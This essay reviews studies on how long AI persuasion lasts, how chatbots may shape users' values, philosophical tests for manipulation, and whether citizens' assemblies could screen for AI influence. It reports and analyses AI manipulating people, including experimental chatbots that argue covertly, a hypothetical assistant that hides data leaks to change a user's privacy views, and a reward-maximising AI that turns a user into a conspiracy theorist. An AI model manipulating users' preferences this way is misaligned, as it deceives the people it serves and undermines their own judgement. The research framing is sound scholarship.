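The warmth people gain towards political opponents by talking to an AI can fade within a week. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had some Democrats talk to a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Immediately afterwards, the first group felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the second. A week later the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Combining this experiment with a similar earlier one gives a difference of 0.12 after a week, so about a tenth to a quarter of the effect remained.

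Changes in moral judgements lasted better in a much smaller experiment. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They discussed four of the acts with a neutral chatbot and four with a persuasive one, which argued for leniency if their first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

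About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that decline leaves a shift of 0.47 points both times, which suggests that the effect lasted without growing, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger.

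The shift could partly be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one next time, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the midpoint on average, so movements from above and below could cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out.

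They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like the persuader. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a larger two-week study, reports that a guided conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was 102% of its original size, although the margin of error includes a loss of about half.

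*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* followed some effects for up to 21 days. Researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken 1,968 participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 made people less confident in their views but failed to make them more confident. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore entrench their opinions less than people might fear, at least in a single conversation.

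The best evidence on how much persuasion remains after a month comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in its three experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate persuasive effect remained for their first conversation and 42% for their second.

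### From two months to ten

Corrections of false beliefs may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and that the reduction persisted two months later (cited in Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). Perhaps people who learn a specific reason to doubt a claim can keep using it, whereas their warmth towards Republicans depends more on whom they have spent time with recently.

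The longest of these follow-ups was in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers at persuading people by text on ten British policy issues. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

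In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone for their views again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the policy experiments replied. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, typically ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

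AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%, but these shares are too imprecise to establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly. AI's lasting advantage may simply come from its larger initial effect. In a separate experiment by the same team, AI also raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

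Other changes in behaviour have lasted longer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in healthcare that gave some patients access to a chatbot for a single medical visit. Three to six months later, there was still an effect on the diagnostic tests they received, although the link to the chatbot had expired after the visit. The patients' preferences may have changed permanently, or the patients may have kept consulting other AI tools. If they did, continued exposure was renewing the influence, as seems to have happened when X users followed new accounts.

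A lasting change in opinion need not come with a lasting change in behaviour, or vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. An assembly member's vote on a recommendation is probably somewhere between an attitude and an action, since it expresses an opinion but also has consequences.

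### What a weekend, a month or a year without AI would remove

If influence fades at a constant rate, as in the simple decay model, retention of 36% to 42% after a month implies a half-life of about three weeks. A fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months implies a half-life of about three and a half months. Given the margin of error around the 1.9, this second half-life could be roughly two to five months, which still excludes three weeks.

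No single decay rate fits both results. A half-life of three weeks would have left less than a hundredth of a point after ten months, while a half-life of three and a half months would have left more than 80% of the effect after the first month.

Differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. The earlier follow-up covered GPT-4o and a wide range of issues, while the later one covered several newer models and ten issues that the debaters chose because they expected to argue them well. But the pattern also resembles Hill and colleagues' finding that most of the effect of campaign advertising disappeared quickly and a small part lasted longer.

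If 39% of the effect is left after one month and 15% after ten, two versions of that pattern fit equally well. In the first, a little over half of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly, halving about every six and a half months. In the second, 85% of the effect halves every 17 days and the other 15% is permanent.

The table shows how much influence a period without AI would remove in each case, both for someone who has just had one persuasive conversation and for someone who has had one every week for four years. It assumes that the effects of conversations add up and that, under slow fading, the short-lived part of each effect halves every four days, as Hill and colleagues estimated for television advertisements.

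| Time without AI | One conversation, slow fading | One conversation, permanent remainder | Four years, slow fading | Four years, permanent remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekend | 17% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| A month | 61% | 61% | 14% | 7% |
| A year | 88% | 85% | 74% | 10% |

A month away from AI would remove most of the effect of one recent conversation but little of the effect of years of conversations. This is because, as in the simple model, the influence that builds up over years is mostly the kind that fades slowly. An assembly that banned AI for a weekend would remove almost none of the effect of long use in either case.

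The estimates for a year are much less certain. The existing follow-ups don't show whether the influence keeps fading slowly or whether some of it is permanent. A long-term user would lose three quarters of the influence in the first case and a tenth in the second. Another survey of the same British participants two years after their conversations would help. By then, about 0.4 of the original 12.9 points would be left if the influence keeps fading, and 1.9 if some of it is permanent. Detecting that difference would require a larger sample than the one that replied in September.

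The four-year columns are also somewhat too high if each repeated conversation about a subject adds less influence than the one before, as the study of repeated climate messages suggested. The total influence would then be smaller, but much of it would probably still come from old conversations and fade slowly.

Counter-argument can undo AI's influence faster than time does. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, AI models talked people into conspiracy theories about as readily as out of them, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. To use this method, organisers must know which claims to correct, and a citizen who has used AI for four years could hardly list everything it has told them.

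### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments mostly tested AIs instructed to change the minds of people who had agreed to talk to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

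Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The large effects in other experiments can still be real, because those experiments ensure that participants receive the persuasive message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so many participants may have received little or no covert argument. If each covert argument had worked as well as the open conversation, an average shift of 0.034 would mean that only about one participant in eleven had received one.

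A passing remark also contains less argument than a debate. An aside in a chat about mortgages might contain one or two checkable claims, while AI models in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models made about 12, and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

The instruction to argue seems to matter as well. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the weak result. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs, found that conversations were much less effective without facts and counterarguments, but about as effective when participants knew the AI would try to persuade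 them.

Timing may have widened the gap, since the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. At the retention rates from the British studies, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14 after one month and about 0.05 after ten months. It would still be larger than the covert effect, but no longer ten times as large.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which only 1.7% of voters replied to text messages from chatbots. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Once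 the cost of reaching people is included, AI is cheaper than traditional methods, but not dramatically so. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, against $100 by traditional methods.

Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. A citizen who asks an AI model whether it should ever lie to protect someone's feelings is listening to the answer, and the question could easily come up at an assembly on AI values. But most models would try to inform them rather than win an argument, so the open conversation in the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of this answer too.

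Eight weeks is also too short to show what a small, steady influence does over years. If the covert arguments had continued at the same rate for four years and 80% of their influence survived each week, the total effect would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations, barely more than after eight weeks. If 99% survived, it would reach about 0.39, slightly more than the effect of the open conversation. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth for covert persuasion.

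### Writing assistants and everyday judgement

AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

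*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result for autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as someone types. In two experiments with 2,582 people, biased suggestions moved the writers' attitudes towards the AI's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, on which American courts already screen jurors, and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them towards a view.

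These studies measured attitudes straight after the writing task, so they don't show how long any effect lasted. People might remember an argument better if they type it themselves than if they only read it, but someone who accepts a suggestion to save time may forget it by the evening.

AI can change what people appear to think even if their own views stay the same. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine language models draft social media posts from people's arguments or polish posts people had written. The models did not always preserve the writer's opinion and could pull posts on a topic in one direction, for example towards support. If many people use the same tool, their posts will look more alike than their beliefs, and readers, including those who have never used AI, may then adjust their own views to what seems to be the general view.

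Repeated contact with a biased AI can also affect people's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a slightly biased AI. They changed their minds about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and over 300 rounds they became more biased themselves. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from forming moral values over several years.

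Evidence on people who regularly ask chatbots for moral advice would be more useful. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and note that people increasingly turn to chatbots for emotional support and second opinions on everyday decisions. But they studied only a few short conversations per participant, and they call for studies that last months or years.

### Nobody has tracked values over years of use

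No published study appears to have measured the same people's values repeatedly over several years of AI use. Researchers have followed some groups for that long, but mainly to learn what the participants think of AI.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) has interviewed and surveyed Chinese painters every year since 2021, with questions such as whether they see AI as a useful aid to creative work. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) surveyed university staff and students between 2024 and 2026 on topics such as training and coursework. It relied partly on a new sample each year, so it is hard to tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered.

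Large national surveys have gaps too. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for repeated questions about AI in four Pew Research Center surveys from November 2021 to August 2024. Of nine topics, only two appeared in at least three surveys. One was whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, and the average answer barely changed even though OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period.

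Following the same people over time also creates problems. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed museum staff about AI in four waves from 2023 to 2026, and the group shrank from 23 people to 19. The two collection researchers left before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had been among AI's strongest critics, so the group may have seemed to warm to AI partly because a critic had left. Yearly interviews may also have encouraged people to think more about AI, or to tell the interviewer a tidy story of personal growth.

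A study that did measure values would still have to separate AI's effect from everything else that happens to people over four years, including elections, wars, new jobs and children. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid AI would not be enough, because the two groups probably differed from the start, and even people who avoid AI read text that others wrote with it.

Researchers could instead randomly assign volunteers to one of two AI models with measurably different leanings and ask the volunteers the same questions about values every year. Outside events would affect both groups about equally, so if the groups' values moved apart, each toward its own model's leanings, the models would be the likely cause. The researchers could then take AI away from a random half of each group for several months to measure how much of the change lasted.

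This design would miss any influence that all the models share, which may be the kind that matters most to an assembly choosing values for AI. Detecting shared influence would require new users, as with X's algorithm. Researchers could give them access at randomly chosen dates and compare those who have it with those still waiting. New users are becoming scarce in countries where most adults have already tried a chatbot, though teenagers and communities with new internet access might still qualify.

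The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each at the end, unless earlier surveys make the estimate more precise. If a third of the volunteers dropped out every year, a four-year study would have to start with about 8,000 in each group. AI developers would probably replace their models several times during the study, so the researchers would have to either keep the old models running or accept that the influence they were studying would change.

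## Which earlier influences should count against a deliberator

Even with a perfect study of how AI changes people's values, an assembly's organisers would still have to decide which changes should disqualify a member. Everyone gets their values from outside sources such as parents, schools, religions or newspapers, so a rule against outside influence would exclude everybody. Judges faced the same difficulty with jurors more than two centuries ago, but their answer works better for questions of fact than for questions of value.

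### Marshall's test for jurors

When former US vice president Aaron Burr stood trial for treason in 1807, almost all the potential jurors had already publicly called him guilty. In *United States v. Burr*, Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a jury with no prior opinions would be desirable but was "perhaps impossible". He therefore accepted jurors with light impressions, which would probably yield to the testimony, and rejected those whose strong and deep impressions would "close the mind" to it. The modern standard for jurors grew out of this distinction.

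Marshall judged jurors' earlier opinions by how closely they bore on the charge against Burr. A juror who believed that Burr had earlier planned treason could serve, because he might still be undecided about whether Burr had dropped the plan. A juror who had concluded that Burr was still pursuing the plan at the time of the alleged crime could not serve, since that opinion went far towards deciding the case. Marshall would also accept a juror who thought that raising an army to overthrow the government was treason, because that was an opinion about the law that he thought everyone must share.

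Jurors decide whether the facts meet a standard set by law, but citizens who choose an alignment target have to set the standard themselves. Suppose they are deciding whether an AI model should remember the private things its users tell it. Evidence can show how often such information leaks and how much remembering it improves the model's answers, but it can't settle how much privacy is worth giving up for better answers. Few people would disqualify someone for being impossible to persuade that torture is acceptable, and a member whose view of the privacy trade-off stays the same after they hear all the evidence isn't necessarily closed-minded either.

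Part of Marshall's test still works, because values often rest on factual beliefs. Someone may care little about privacy because they think companies never leak data. If they learn of a serious leak and refuse to consider it, they have closed their mind in the way that worried Marshall.

Marshall also imagined a panel of people who had publicly insisted that Burr was innocent, and thought nobody would call them impartial. He therefore could not consistently accept jurors who had publicly insisted that Burr was guilty. Organisers can apply the same check to their own decisions. If they would exclude a member whom AI had made less protective of privacy, they should also exclude one whom AI had made more protective by the same means. Their objection then has to concern how the person came to hold the value, and philosophers have proposed several tests for judging that.

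### Testing one changed value

Nora, an invented citizen, has talked with an AI assistant almost every day for three years. At the start, she refused to let any app store her medical details. Now she thinks assistants should remember everything users tell them unless the users object.

Her view could have changed in several ways. Perhaps the assistant explained how pooled medical records help researchers find drug side effects, and she checked the claim and found it convincing. Perhaps every useful service required her data and she got used to handing it over. Or perhaps she could have switched to a more private service at any time, but the assistant always called data storage "personalisation" and never mentioned leaks.

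The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is whether people want to have the desires that move them. Course notes from Pomona College quote his example of an unwilling addict, who feels that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Nora is in the opposite position if, on reflection, she is glad to have her relaxed attitude to privacy.

But the influence may also have shaped Nora's reflection. She would probably endorse her view even if the assistant had hidden the leaks from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a manipulated person's judgements about their own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Checking those judgements against still higher ones leads to an infinite regress. Defenders reply that endorsement counts only if the reflection is free of distorting factors or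 has the right kind of history.

The timing of the endorsement matters too, because approval straight after a conversation is a poor substitute for endorsement on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that users might form distorted beliefs or hand over their judgement. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs were rated approvingly more often than usual. Yet some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

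Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argued that a coherent set of values is not enough for autonomy, because someone could condition a person so thoroughly that their whole life would be coherent and still manipulated. He looked instead at how the person's desires developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. Third, the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

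Nora passes if she changed her mind by checking the medical research, but fails if she would have objected on noticing what the assistant kept leaving out. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This general dislike of persuasion does not show that Nora would have resisted this particular change.

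People can also resist changes for the better. A man raised to despise foreigners might have resisted becoming more tolerant if he had noticed it happening. A defender of Christman can reply that the condition concerns the process, so the man meets it if he would have accepted meeting foreigners as a fair way to form an opinion of them. If he would have refused to meet any, the defender could dismiss the refusal as irrational, but then somebody else has to decide which refusals are rational. Christman wanted to leave as much as possible to the person's own view of the process. He argued that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way.

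It is also unclear which Nora should judge, the one who began using the assistant or the one who has used it for three years. Christman later turned to a condition of non-alienation, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) examines. Roughly, a person who learns how a value developed must not come to see it as foreign. This makes the test easier to apply, because somebody can tell Nora what the assistant left out and see how she reacts. But the Nora who reacts already has the new values, so this test also has Frankfurt's problem.

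Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such a preference adaptive, meaning that a lack of options has changed what someone wants without their noticing. Feminist philosophers have applied the idea to women whose preferences adjust to oppressive conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* includes among its hard cases. Nora's preference is adaptive if she stopped caring about privacy because no useful service offered it. One sign would be her starting to care again as soon as a good private service appeared.

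Adapting to limits is often sensible, though, and people who call a contented person's preferences defective may soon feel entitled to overrule them. Elster replied by distinguishing unconscious adaptation from deliberate character planning, in which people choose to want what they can get. Few people could confidently say which they had done. In Nora's case, the assistant's conversations may not be the cause. A neighbour who has never used AI but shops and banks online has faced the same lack of private services, and may have adapted in the same way.

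A further test is whether the influence engaged Nora's reasoning or replaced it. Sharma and colleagues use a similar idea when they look for conversations in which users delegate moral judgements to the AI. They found severe signs of each kind of distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, someone who has three conversations a day for three years, or about 3,300 in total, could have up to three severe cases of a given kind. That rate is an average, and the problem is much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

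The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to make precise. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that victims of guilt trips and peer pressure usually keep reasoning, so a strict definition excludes these cases. A loose definition that covers every non-rational influence would count a graphic warning about smoking as manipulation. Moti Gorin instead defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons perfectly well. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to the reasons they have.

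These definitions fit the assistant that mentioned only personalisation, because Nora may have reasoned sensibly from a one-sided account. The encyclopedia notes that it is still difficult to decide what kind of reasons manipulation must interfere with. Both definitions also require intent, but an assistant might use a soothing word simply because users responded well to it during training.

| How Nora's view changed | Does she endorse it on reflection? | Would she have accepted the process? | Is it free of adaptation to limited options? | Did it engage her reasoning? |
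|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checked evidence about medical research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every useful service demanded her data | Probably | Doubtful | No | Barely |
| The assistant used soothing words and omitted leaks | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Yes, but with misleading information |

All these tests work only if Nora's values really changed, and a different answer on a different day does not establish that, because fatigue or inattention can change an answer as easily as reflection can. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and between sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the trade-offs were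 harder. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went on, while others varied more or less at random.

### Why an AI system may gain by changing preferences

Keswani and colleagues also ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither when someone's moral views change. Developers usually avoid the question by training a system to maximise a reward, a score for how well its behaviour satisfies people, as if their preferences were fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model without that assumption. At each step, the AI's action can change both the outside world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the person scores each action.

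In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him a theory at every step matches that total after two steps and exceeds it after three.

Over ten steps, the AI earns −100 once and +100 nine times, a total of +800, if each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The same ten steps would score −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his later ones. An AI that maximises the score by Bob's preferences at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist against his original preferences. It doesn't need to want to deceive him, because changing his mind produces the highest score.

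Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems resemble this case when developers train them to maximise engagement over time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers may leave even more room for influence, because it gives no weight to the raters' original preferences. These arguments about what training rewards explain how Nora's assistant could have learned to weaken her concern for privacy without anyone planning it, but they don't show that it did.

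Scoring everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob only if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he started out as a believer, the AI would have reason to keep him one, and to draw him back if he began to doubt. This scoring can also reward an AI for changing someone into a person who is unhappy with the result. In one example, the AI pushes a man named Derek to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, although he will hate the life once he has it.

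Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and found that each either risked undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be much use. The strictest allowed only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as inaction, so in Bob's case the AI could do nothing.

The scores alone can't show whether an influence is bad. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves could produce the same scores as the conspiracy theories. Most people would judge the two cases differently because they already think a love of music is better than a belief in conspiracies.

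### Limits on influence and the risk of freezing values

Kanwal and Tran (2026) say in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on preferences is unavoidable, and they propose limits on it instead of a ban. Under these limits, an AI system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, lead them somewhere they later regret, or shift their preferences too far or too fast. It should not add to factual errors that affect what they want. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

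Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing how preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed under some baseline. Suppose Nora's concern for privacy fell from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale over the three years, but would have fallen to 75 without the assistant. The assistant's influence is then 25 points, not 30. Nobody can observe the 75 directly, so researchers would have to estimate it from people who did not use the assistant.

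Choosing a baseline also involves a value judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational AI it might be a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Their test for regret has the familiar weakness of relying on the preferences people have at the end. An AI that changed those preferences thoroughly enough would pass the test, and only the other limits could rule it out.

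*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes safeguards that get stricter as an AI's power over preferences grows. They include disclosure, ways to contest the influence, endorsement on reflection and the ability to reverse the change. Reversal may be the hardest to provide, given that switching off X's feed algorithm did little to change long-term users' opinions.

Strict limits could also keep people's values from developing. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose personal assistants learn their values and then reinforce them. Because an assistant learns from the past, it pulls its user back towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in.

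A simplified version of their equations shows how this works. Suppose the values that best suit a society's circumstances shift by one point a year, and each year a person closes a fifth of the gap between those values and their own. The person ends up five points behind, because a fifth of that gap equals the yearly shift. Now add an assistant that each year pulls the person a tenth of the way back towards its picture of their values, and corrects a tenth of the error in that picture. The person ends up ten points behind. If the assistant corrects only a twentieth of the error each year, the gap grows to fifteen points, but if it corrects half, the gap is six.

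These figures are invented, and the simulation assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, which people would dispute. But it suggests that AI can influence people by keeping their values from changing, which a comparison of their values before and after they used AI would miss. Suppose insurers began to infer illnesses from chat records. Nora might have become more protective of her data if her assistant had not kept treating her as someone who doesn't mind sharing it. Her answers would be the same as three years earlier, even though the assistant had influenced them.

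Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt as people change. They cite two philosophers who oppose tying people to their current values. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person in ways they could not have understood beforehand. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. On his view, Nora's earlier concern for privacy still gets some weight but does not automatically decide her choice. He leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the weights.

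### When the new values may be better

Developers sometimes build AI systems to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which would be nearly useless if they left their users unchanged. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. In experiments, conversations with AI have also weakened conspiracy beliefs and made people more willing to admit they might be wrong. Few organisers would want to exclude a citizen for changing in either of these ways.

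Calling such changes contamination assumes that the earlier values were better. Nora's original caution may have come from a frightening news story about hackers, or from a parent who distrusted all institutions. If she had spent the three years talking to a priest, a union organiser or a well-read friend and come to care less about privacy, nobody would suggest keeping her out of the assembly. Her earlier values were also shaped by outside influences, so if organisers got her to set aside everything she learned from the assistant, they would only give those older influences more weight.

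The argument is strongest if the assistant corrected a factual mistake or gave Nora reasons she could examine, and much weaker if it misled her. Sharma and colleagues would also object to an assistant that substituted its own judgement for hers, however good that judgement was, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves. Someone who cares only about reaching the right values may not mind how Nora got there, but an assembly has reason to mind because its members are supposed to contribute their own judgement. A member who repeats an assistant's conclusion without understanding it adds little to the discussion.

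AI differs from the well-read friend in two ways that don't depend on whether the new values are better. One model can push millions of people in the same direction, so the views of an assembly's members may be less independent than they look. The company behind the model may also profit from the assembly's decision. Marshall noted that the law kept even a distant relative of a party off the jury because the connection alone justified suspicion, even if the relative had never met the party and sincerely denied any prejudice.

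A developer that profits from storing users' data has a comparable stake in a vote on whether AI should store it. Nora's assistant is therefore a more suspect influence on that question than on, say, whether AI should tell white lies. She could still be right about privacy, since a company can profit from a sound argument, and the other members would still need to answer it.

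## Whether citizens whose values formed with AI could be screened

Suppose an AI developer asks a panel of citizens whether its model should remember what users tell it. Like Nora, many of the people it might invite have talked with AI for years. The organisers wonder whether they could treat this experience the way courts treat pretrial publicity. Each of the courts' remedies has a rough counterpart for citizen panels, though some seem untried.

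| Court remedy | Counterpart for a citizens' panel | Nearest thing anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|
| Voir dire | Questions about AI use | Pollsters ask them, for other purposes |
| Challenge for cause | Removing heavy users | Apparently untried |
| Change of venue | Recruiting where few people use AI | Apparently untried |
| Continuance | Months without AI before the panel meets | Paid breaks of several weeks from social media |
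| Judicial instructions | Warnings about AI persuasion | Experiments in which the warning came before the conversation |

### Asking people about their AI use

A questionnaire could ask people how often they use AI, when they started, which models they use and what for. These questions are about behaviour, so they avoid the main weakness of asking jurors whether they can be fair. The answers would identify Nora, who knows that she talks to an assistant almost every day.

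Screening questions about AI use would miss people who come across AI without thinking of themselves as users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Another 10% were not sure whether they did. Writing assistants are even easier to overlook, because few people would mention one if asked about chatbots. Yet in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions while they wrote a post.

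The number of unexposed people therefore depends on how exposure is measured. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which relies on data from the company's own products, reports that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, so more than two thirds did not. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that only 38% of adults never used AI in their personal lives. If reading an AI search summary counts as exposure, at most 30% are unexposed, the share who told Pew that they never read one.

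How much people use AI is also a poor guide to how it affects their values. A programmer who has AI correct code all day would look heavily exposed, but someone who asks it once a month whether to forgive a parent would not. Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. Only one adult in ten uses them for emotional support, though Pew Research Center puts the figure at one in five for adults under 30. Organisers would learn more by asking what people discuss with AI than by asking how many hours they spend on it.

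Even people who have had the same conversations may react differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed easiest to convince, while some people with more extreme views held firmly to theirs. In *Just the Facts*, AI likewise reduced conspiracy beliefs more in people who scored higher on open-minded thinking or trusted AI more. A perfect test for influence might therefore remove many of the people best suited to a discussion and keep people who resist argument.

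Some answers will also be wrong. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. Someone who is embarrassed about asking a chatbot for moral advice may leave it out, especially if admitting it could keep them off the panel.

### Whom exclusion would remove

Removing heavy AI users would be like a challenge for cause in jury selection. Organisers would have to choose a cut-off, such as daily use, and almost any choice would remove some groups much more than others.

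| Population | Group least likely to use AI | Group most likely to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, by age | 65 and over: 23% | 18 to 29: 66% |
| US adults, by income | Lower: 41% | Upper: 66% |
| US adults, by education | High school or less: 50% | Bachelor's degree or more: 78% |
| EU residents, by age | 65 to 74: 7% | 16 to 24: 64% |
| EU residents, by education | Little or none: 22% | High: 49% |
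| EU residents, by country | Romania: 18% | Denmark: 48% |

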